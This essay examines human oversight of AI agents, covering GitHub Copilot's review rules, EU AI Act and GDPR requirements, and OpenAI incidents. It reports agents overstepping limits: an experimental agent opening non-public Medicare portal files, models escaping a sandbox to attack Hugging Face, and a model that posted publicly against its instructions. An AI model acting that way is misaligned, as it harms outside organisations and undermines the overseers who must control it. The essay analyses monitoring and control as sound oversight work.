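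Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores each saved set of changes as a commit. A developer can work on a branch, a separate line of commits, without affecting the main version. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to show how the branch differs from the main version and ask others to review it. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the main version. Administrators can set branch protection rules that restrict merging, for example by requiring passing tests or approval from a second person.

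Suppose the potter now pays a freelance developer to help with her shop and asks an agent to add gift vouchers. The agent might break the checkout twice while it works, but her customers won't notice because they are still using the main version. If she dislikes the result, she can close the pull request and lose only the cost of the agent's work. One review at the end replaces what might have been dozens of permission prompts.

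Waiting to review an agent's work until it is finished is safe only if the work stays on its branch, since a pull request shows only changes to the code. Merging makes mistakes harder to undo, because many teams publish the main version automatically. A developer can undo a merged change with another commit, but this won't refund customers who paid too much for a voucher.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

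Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting site GitHub, works this way. Only people with permission to change a repository can give it tasks. It can add commits to only one branch, either one created for the task or the branch of a pull request where someone has asked for its help. A firewall restricts its internet access. It can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own as ready for review.

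According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who requested the work can't provide a required approval either. If the potter's repository requires one approval and she assigned the vouchers to Copilot, her freelancer has to approve them. Without this rule, the agent would count as the author and she could approve the code as its independent reviewer, so it could reach the shop without a second person reading it. When the agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes its pull requests to whoever set up the automation, and that person can't approve them. These rules matter only if the repository requires approvals. If the potter worked alone, she would probably leave that requirement off and merge Copilot's work herself.

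By default, GitHub also requires someone with permission to change the repository to press "Approve and run workflows" before automated workflows, such as tests, run on Copilot's code. Workflows may have access to passwords and tokens, which code on an unmerged branch could use to do damage. Waiting for approval slows down testing. If Copilot submits four versions and each waits half an hour, the tests finish two hours later.

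In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets these workflows run without waiting for approval. A team whose workflows have no access to secrets or important systems loses little protection by using it. GitHub advises other teams to take particular care with changes to workflow files, which determine what will run.

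The agent's commits also leave an audit trail. Each one lists Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and links to a log of the session. An investigator can trace a faulty line of code to the person who requested it and see what else the agent did in that session. Copilot also signs its commits, which shows that nobody has altered them. It began doing so in April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, teams couldn't use the agent in repositories that required signed commits.

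### Review time when output doubles

Suppose a team's reviewers have 20 hours a week in total, and its developers open 40 pull requests a week. Each pull request gets 30 minutes. If agents double the output to 80 and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each gets 15 minutes. If the reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each, the queue grows by 40 a week. After four weeks, 160 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will take four weeks to reach the front.

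The team could also let some pull requests through without human review. The time it needs is

$$H = N \cdot q \cdot t$$

where $H$ is the reviewers' total hours, $N$ the number of pull requests, $q$ the share that a person reviews and $t$ the average time for each. If $N$ doubles and $H$ stays the same, then $q$ or $t$ has to fall to keep the queue from growing.

Even a team with time to spare can develop long delays before its output doubles, because pull requests arrive unevenly. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average time from opening a pull request to the end of its review is

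$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of pull requests the team can review per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. If the team can review one an hour and one arrives every two hours, the average is two hours. If output then rises by 90%, the average becomes 20 hours.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

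The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI tools may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month, and estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

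They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
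| Median size in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total also grew much larger, which implies that the number without human review grew about ninefold.

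These figures also suggest that reviewers had little capacity for more careful work. If there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers, and 21% of the pull requests received comments, each reviewer commented on only about 1.1 times as many as before. He et al. found that the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have come from reviewers who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones.

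Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of review. Among all merged pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

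He et al. describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because volume also rose, roughly five times as many pull requests were not merged, though some may still have been open. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because more lenient review lets more code through.

Outcomes after merging are more informative. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week or two of an AI-authored change, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. These measures don't capture bugs that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. They are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

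He et al. call their productivity estimates an "upper envelope", meaning that most companies should expect less. The company they studied was young and keen on AI, didn't limit spending on AI tools, and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI was only about 12%, which could be due to chance.

### From code to releases

Merging a pull request doesn't necessarily give users anything new. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180%, but they raised the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and the number of releases (packaged versions of a project) by only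 30%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, output would be

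$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the code that AI supplies and $E$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both would double output.

Review is only one of the human stages, so these results don't show how much of the loss it causes. Each release could also contain more improvements than before, so counting releases may understate the gain. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these agents can't publish software directly, so the 30% reflects the earlier tools. However, Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in major app stores without an increase in total use, so the extra code doesn't seem to have produced much that people wanted.

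### Letting AI review the code

The easiest way to add review capacity is to use an AI reviewer. Copilot code review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, and costs between 5 cents and 5 dollars in AI credits, depending on the size of the change and the thoroughness of the review. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent.

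Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and any new commit cancels the approval. The announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot can approve code that Copilot wrote. If it can, the rule that prevents the potter from approving her own agent's work no longer guarantees that a second person reads it, although someone would still have to merge the pull request.

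The evidence for AI review is encouraging but weak. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviews became the norm without a rise in the share of reverts. But the developers, the tools and the amount of code all changed at the same time, and no comparison group kept human review. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers. GitHub warns that Copilot can miss problems and advises users to add a human review.

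Copilot's approval may also add less than a second person's. By default, GitHub's agent already runs Copilot code review on its work before finishing a pull request, so another Copilot review could easily miss the same mistakes.

GitHub's documentation describes two further weaknesses. Copilot doesn't review files that list a project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on, so someone could add a malicious package there. GitHub's own agent checks new dependencies against a database of known threats, but this doesn't cover code from other authors. Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets a pull request change the standards Copilot judges it by. Teams that let Copilot approve code should require a person to review changes to dependency and instruction files.

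### Smaller pull requests

Small changes are easier for reviewers to understand, but AI seems to be making changes larger. In the data from He and colleagues, AI-authored pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. GitHub now offers stacked pull requests, which divide a large change into an ordered series of smaller ones, but GitHub provides no evidence that they save time or help reviewers catch more mistakes.

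Splitting a change into smaller pull requests can make review take longer, because the reviewer reads the same amount of code and has to understand the purpose of each pull request. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to understand the purpose of any pull request and another minute for every ten lines. A 600-line change takes 65 minutes, while six changes of 100 lines take 15 minutes each, or 90 minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile if the reviewer finds more bugs or can approve the simple parts while someone fixes the rest. The team would save time only if the agent wrote less code or the reviewer could skip some of the parts.

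### Spending review time on risky changes

Reviewing by risk lets a team skip human review where it matters least. In the earlier example, the team had 20 hours to review 80 pull requests, or 15 minutes each. If 60 are routine and an AI reviewer can approve them, people can spend an hour on each of the other 20.

GitHub supports this by letting repository administrators choose which file paths Copilot's approval covers. The potter could let Copilot approve changes to product descriptions and require her freelancer to approve changes to the checkout. But a file's location is only a rough guide to risk. A product description that promises free worldwide delivery could cost her more than a bug in the checkout.

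No study has compared reviewing pull requests according to risk with reviewing them all equally. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. The researchers couldn't determine whether the company had chosen the right pull requests for this process.

A team could also assign the riskiest work to its most experienced reviewers. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes from junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement. Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. The episode is therefore not evidence for or against senior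 review.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A team could also check a random sample of the pull requests it skips. Reading three of the 60 routine pull requests each week, at 30 minutes each, would take an hour and a half and could show whether the AI reviewer was approving changes that a person would have stopped.

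## Oversight after the fact: OpenAI's agent on an Australian Medicare portal

A pull request holds an agent's code back until someone has reviewed it. When an agent searches the web, people can only review its requests afterwards, in the logs, because each request reaches someone else's computer as soon as the agent sends it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found out in August and told the agency in September.

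According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was meant to answer from published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of Medicare's statistics portal and searched there. The model was experimental and for internal use only, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

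### From the access to the notice

In November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives the dates on which Services Australia contacted the country's cyber-intelligence agency and OpenAI.

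| Australian date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
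| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

The delay between the agent opening the files and the email was 83 days, using either country's dates for both events. Many reports say 84 days because they count from 18 June, the US date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email.

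### Four delays before anyone told the agency

To warn the people affected by an agent's action, the agent's operator has to detect the action, understand it, decide to tell them and deliver the message. At OpenAI, detection took up to 54 days, and the other three steps together took at least 29 days. The length of each of those three steps can't be worked out from the known dates.

People could not have shortened the first delay much by reading logs. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If software flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 cases. At an hour each, five people working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to read them. People did control when the search began, but OpenAI started it only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. Before then, nobody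 had a reason to open the records that contained the evidence.

Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Software could also have alerted a person to those failed attempts, and that person might have intervened before the agent opened any Medicare files.

OpenAI has since become much faster at detection. In September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The total of 18 minutes compares with up to 54 days for the Medicare access.

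OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of this work was necessary, because the agents had also visited the websites of three other Australian public bodies, and a government that gets an urgent warning about every automated visit will soon stop treating the warnings as urgent. The facts were also hard to settle. Marles said in September that the three other visits appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI later reported that two of the sites had returned technical configuration as well as statistics.

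The delay in deciding to notify was the easiest one for a person to shorten. OpenAI held back its warning because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. A two-sentence email on 12 August would have reached Services Australia 29 days earlier, even if the investigation had gone no faster. The agency could then have started looking for the vulnerability while OpenAI continued investigating.

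Waiting didn't produce a reliable account. OpenAI wrote in the email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement from later that month, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Someone at Services Australia who relied on the email might have seen no need to replace any passwords or keys.

OpenAI's best excuse is that nobody had settled what a company should report. After an earlier incident, it said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour in training and testing, according to Satter, a Reuters journalist. The lack of a standard may leave doubt about whether to report minor cases, but it is a poor reason to leave a government agency unaware of a security flaw in its website for a month.

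Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, didn't make that excuse when he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the response "was not good enough" and that it is "better to inform, even with partial information." He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future.

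Faster detection wouldn't have helped Services Australia much without that change. If OpenAI had caught the agent within 18 minutes and then taken the same 29 days to investigate and write, the agency would still have waited until the middle of July.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI sent the notice to a public address for reporting security problems. The message was five paragraphs long and ended with "Best". In it, OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security team and provide evidence, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. This would be a normal way for an outside researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting what its own model had done and had better ways to reach the government. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the incident, though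 Altman may not have known about it.

Services Australia added its own delays. Its cybersecurity operations centre is staffed around the clock, but its staff checked the public inbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency asked OpenAI for details 12 days after the email arrived. A person could have shortened both waits, most simply by phoning OpenAI on the day the email was found.

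The agency hadn't noticed the access either, so until the email arrived, only people at OpenAI could have known about it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems hadn't detected the access. The portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

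### What later review can do

OpenAI could still use the logs to reconstruct the question the agent had been trying to answer and the sites it had tried. The same review found the visits to the other public bodies, and OpenAI later added a fifth service to the list, a record of bushfires in New South Wales. Kwon said the company was extending the search to tests going back to November 2025.

Developers can also use old logs to test new monitoring. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face in the recorded attack. Because OpenAI built these safeguards after studying that attack, the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar incident. It is still better evidence than a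 description of the monitoring, and it gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its current system would have caught the Medicare agent and paged a person.

But once an agent has read a file, nobody can undo that. By August, OpenAI could tell the agency about the vulnerability and repair its own safeguards, so the review protected only against future agents.

### What an audit trail must contain

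OpenAI says that the agent took actions "that we had not authorised it to take". As with the potter's domain purchase, a log of the agent's requests couldn't establish this. If Services Australia had hired OpenAI to test its security, an agent might have sent exactly the same requests with permission. An action $a$ at time $t$ is authorised only if there is some grant of permission $g$ that covers it:

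$$\text{Authorised}(a,t) \iff \exists g:\; a \in \text{scope}(g) \;\land\; t \in \text{period}(g) \;\land\; \text{issuer}(g) \text{ had the power to grant it}$$

An action log contains only $a$ and $t$, so an investigator has to guess $g$ afterwards from the memory of people with an interest in the answer.

An audit trail therefore needs at least six things.

| Record | Question it answers | The Medicare case |
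|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which model, version and run acted? | An experimental model that OpenAI used internally |
| Responsible person | Who answers for it? | OpenAI, as a company |
| Authority relied on | Which instruction, token or mandate allowed the action? | A research task meant to use published statistics |
| Action | What did the agent read, change or send? | It read internal files and wrote files on the server |
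| Time | When, and in which time zone? | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the United States |
| What the approver saw | Did the approval cover this action? | Nobody approved the access |

The third row is hard to fill in because OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. The company says its models "are supposed to" answer such questions from public statistics. That could mean that the agent ignored a written instruction, that a technical restriction failed, or that OpenAI's staff expected this behavior but never put it into the task. Each problem would need a different fix. The audit trail should therefore keep the exact instructions and permissions in force when the agent acted, because staff may have rewritten both by the time anyone investigates.

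The last row matters most when someone did click "approve". Suppose an employee had seen the request "Continue searching for medicine statistics?" and agreed. If the log showed only "approved" beside her name, she would appear to have allowed the agent to open internal files. Keeping the text she saw would show that she hadn't. Where a dispute is possible, she could also sign that text, as a buyer signs a payment mandate. If an automated reviewer made the decision, the record should name the reviewer and its version so that nobody later mistakes its approval for a person's.

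The agent must not be able to edit these records. An agent that can write files on a server may also be able to change the logs there, so the operator needs to keep its own copy where the agent can't change it. The affected website also needs a way to match that copy to its own records. If the operator included a run number in each request and repeated it in any later notice, the website's security team could find the agent's visits in minutes.

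These records matter more when an agent submits something to a public body. Suppose the potter's agent applies to her council for a market stall and ticks a box declaring that she has liability insurance when she doesn't. The council's log shows a declaration in her name but doesn't show that she never saw the question. A false report to a regulator would be worse, because officials might begin investigating an innocent business before anyone reads the agent's log. The operator could then withdraw the report, but the officials would already have lost time and the business would already have faced an inquiry. For such submissions, a person should see the exact text before the agent sends it, and the receiving body should get the name of the agent's operator and a contact who can answer questions that day.

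### The model that OpenAI took offline

On 20 July 2026, about a month after the Medicare access and before OpenAI knew of it, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The paper reported problems with a model trained for long-running tasks, which some OpenAI employees were using for their work. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one case, it posted to public code repositories although its instructions were to post only on Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

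OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures. People at the company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model further and gave users a better view of its work and more control over it. They also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, since steps that each look harmless can add up to an escape attempt. They then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so a company also needs to be able to intervene, pause and roll back.

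This decision came much sooner after the behaviour than the Medicare decision did, probably in part because employees were using the model and had reason to look at what it did. No employee was waiting for the answer about skin medicines in the Medicare run.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but objects to treating monitoring as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around restrictions. If a company catches one attempt, patches that gap and resumes, he argues, the underlying tendency remains. The Medicare incident supports him on this point. It involved the same habit of treating a refusal as an obstacle, in a training and evaluation run that a pause in employees' use of one model would not have stopped. But his objection is to resuming too readily, and a company that can't pause quickly has even less chance to fix the underlying problem.

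### Who can stop an agent, and how soon

The person who receives an alert needs the power to stop the agent without asking a manager, because the agent keeps working while she looks for one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI adopted in August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

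The most useful part of this rule is that someone who is unsure has to stop the agent rather than let it continue. But at one tool call every ten seconds, an agent could still make 360 calls in the hour the rule allows. The Medicare access happened at around 4 to 5 a.m., so a stop on this schedule might have come too late to prevent it, though it would have given OpenAI a chance to warn the agency the same day.

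Fast actions that nobody can undo therefore need a technical barrier. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages for research tasks. An agent that reads a stored copy of the Medicare portal can't break into the real one, even if nobody is monitoring it.

Restarting an agent calls for a slower decision than stopping it, made by different people. The responder who stopped the agent may not know whether the website or the model was at fault, and the team that wants the agent's results has an incentive to be optimistic. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

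The owners of the affected website have the least power. If Services Australia had noticed the agent, it could have blocked it from the portal, but it couldn't have stopped the run or prevented the agent from trying another site. For that, it would have needed to know whose agent it was and whom to call.

### What stopping costs a long task

Most of the lost time comes from false alarms. If a 25-hour run has six of them and a person needs 30 minutes to clear each one, stopping the agent at every alarm adds three hours, or 12%. Letting it continue during each review avoids the delay but gives an agent that really is misbehaving another 30 minutes. A sensible compromise is to cut the agent's network access at once and let it keep working on files it already has. A false alarm then causes little delay, and a misbehaving agent can't reach anyone else's systems during the review.

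Monitoring takes computing power even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches, Help Net Security reports. Pausing whole programmes is more disruptive. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote of the July pause that a "well loved system" had gone offline "at expense to internal acceleration", according to thezvi. In November, the company said that its new requirements were slowing its releases. These accounts all come from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing willing to make sacrifices for safety, and none includes an estimate of what the lost time cost.

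How much work is lost when someone stops a single task depends largely on whether the software saves the agent's progress. If someone stops an agent after 20 hours and nothing is saved, all 20 hours are lost. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, the loss is at most one hour, and half an hour on average. The agent may also have to repeat a few steps, because some of its tokens may expire and websites may change during the pause.

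The person who restarts a task should resume from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. The latest checkpoint may include the plan that led to the unwanted action, and the agent could carry on with it. For the Medicare agent, the right checkpoint would probably be one from before its failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare, even though it had done nothing to the Medicare portal by then.

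## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

OpenAI can change its own rules for stopping an agent at any time, but European Union law will soon require some AI systems to let a person step in. The main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must allow human oversight. Most coding and shopping agents aren't high-risk, so the article doesn't apply to them.

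### Which agents are high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk. An agent that builds the potter's shop and buys her domain is in neither group.

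That could change if she advertised for an assistant, received 600 applications and told the same agent to rank them. The Act classes the ranking of job applicants as high-risk. It exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, as a ranking of applicants normally does. Under Article 25, someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the duties of its provider, the company that developed it. The potter could then be legally responsible for the software's design, even though she can't change it.

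Companies with stand-alone systems, such as one that ranks applicants, originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of late 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet, so courts haven't had occasion to decide what it requires of an agent.

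### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do (activeMind.legal reproduces most of the wording). The provider must make this possible, in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

On an agent platform, for example, a larger company might run an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails the rejections. Before the first run, a personnel manager sees a consent screen requesting access to the applicant database and the company's email. She clicks "allow", and the agent never requests her approval again.

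| What Article 14 says she must be able to do | What she would need during the run | What the consent screen gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | A list of known weaknesses and a live record of its actions | A list of the access it wants |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output | Training, and a display that doesn't push her to agree | Nothing |
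| Interpret the output correctly | The evidence behind each ranking | Nothing, because no ranking exists yet |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A way to change a ranking or withdraw a rejection | Nothing |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A control that works quickly and leaves the applications in order | At most, a permission she can revoke later |

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the second person sees the first one's answer, or if both misread the same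 blurred photograph. Police are among the most likely users of these systems, but EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to keep the text an approver saw, although an investigator would often need it.

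Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare incident, which OpenAI found within two months. But when OpenAI's Jason Kwon testified in October, the company was searching tests from as far back as the previous November. A company that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have had them for about the first five of those eleven months.

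### Is one consent screen enough?

The text of Article 14 suggests that consent given in advance isn't enough. People must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", as quoted in humanoversaight's *Article 14*. The personnel manager consented before that period began, when the agent hadn't yet produced a ranking she could override or started sending emails she could interrupt. The article also refers to a decision to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which she can't make until she knows the situation.

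Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and the manager may be able to stop the agent at any moment by withdrawing her consent. If so, the platform complies because she can stop the agent, and the consent screen at the start contributes very little. She also has to know when to stop it, so someone has to watch the run or receive alerts from it.

The control has to work quickly as well. If the agent sends $r$ rejections a minute, the number that go out after a fault begins is

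$$k = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time before she notices the fault and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time before her command takes effect. At six a minute, with ten minutes to notice and one to stop, 66 people receive a wrong rejection. If revoking consent leaves an existing token working for an hour, as it can on Railway, the number rises to 420. And if the platform holds every rejection until 5 p.m., she can stop the agent at any time that day and nobody receives a wrong email. For this job, a delay before sending protects applicants better than a faster stop button does.

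The agent must also stop in a safe state. If the person overseeing a hiring agent stops it halfway, some applicants may have received a rejection email while the database still lists them as candidates. The platform should finish or undo the agent's work on the current application, then show the overseer which applications the agent has dealt with.

Surapani and colleagues want systems to authorise each tool call when it happens, and they want a person to be able to intervene during the run and contest the result afterwards. But they point out that checking single actions doesn't solve the problem of limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. Each of the 600 rejections might pass a check, even if the agent has rejected nearly every applicant over 50. To notice that, the manager needs a summary of the run as well as a list of emails.

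A platform would therefore have a good case that it complies with Article 14 if it gave a trained person a live view of the run, alerts, a stop control that the agent can't disable, and some time to reverse results before they affect anyone. It could still start with a consent screen that sets what the agent may access.

### Decisions reserved for a person

An overseer under Article 14 can do the job properly without ever intervening, but other laws require a person to take part in the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that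 relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's risk classes. A company whose agent rejects job applicants on its own may therefore already be breaking EU law, even though Article 14 of the AI Act won't apply to it for more than a year. California's 2026 law similarly prohibits dismissals decided by AI alone.

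Such rules would be easy to get around if any click counted as a human decision. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined cases in which Uber had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

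The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse a loan. This is true even if an employee at the lender signs the refusal, when the score has in effect decided the outcome.

Suppose an employer's agent recommends that a manager dismiss 40 warehouse workers, and she has an hour to review them, or 90 seconds each. For one worker she sees "14 late arrivals, dismiss" and clicks "confirm". With half an hour for the case, she could compare the clock records with the shift plan and ask the worker for an explanation. She might learn that on 11 of those days the company had moved the start of the shift without updating the agent. A click after that kind of review would record a real decision, provided she could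 also refuse the recommendation without getting into trouble.

Reviewing all 40 cases this way would take 20 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on 40 people's jobs, and dismissals are rare enough for most employers to manage it. A rule like this would be unworkable for a coding agent's shell commands.

### Singapore's checkpoints and earned autonomy

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the framework asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. These should be triggered by a high-stakes decision, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour or a boundary the user has set.

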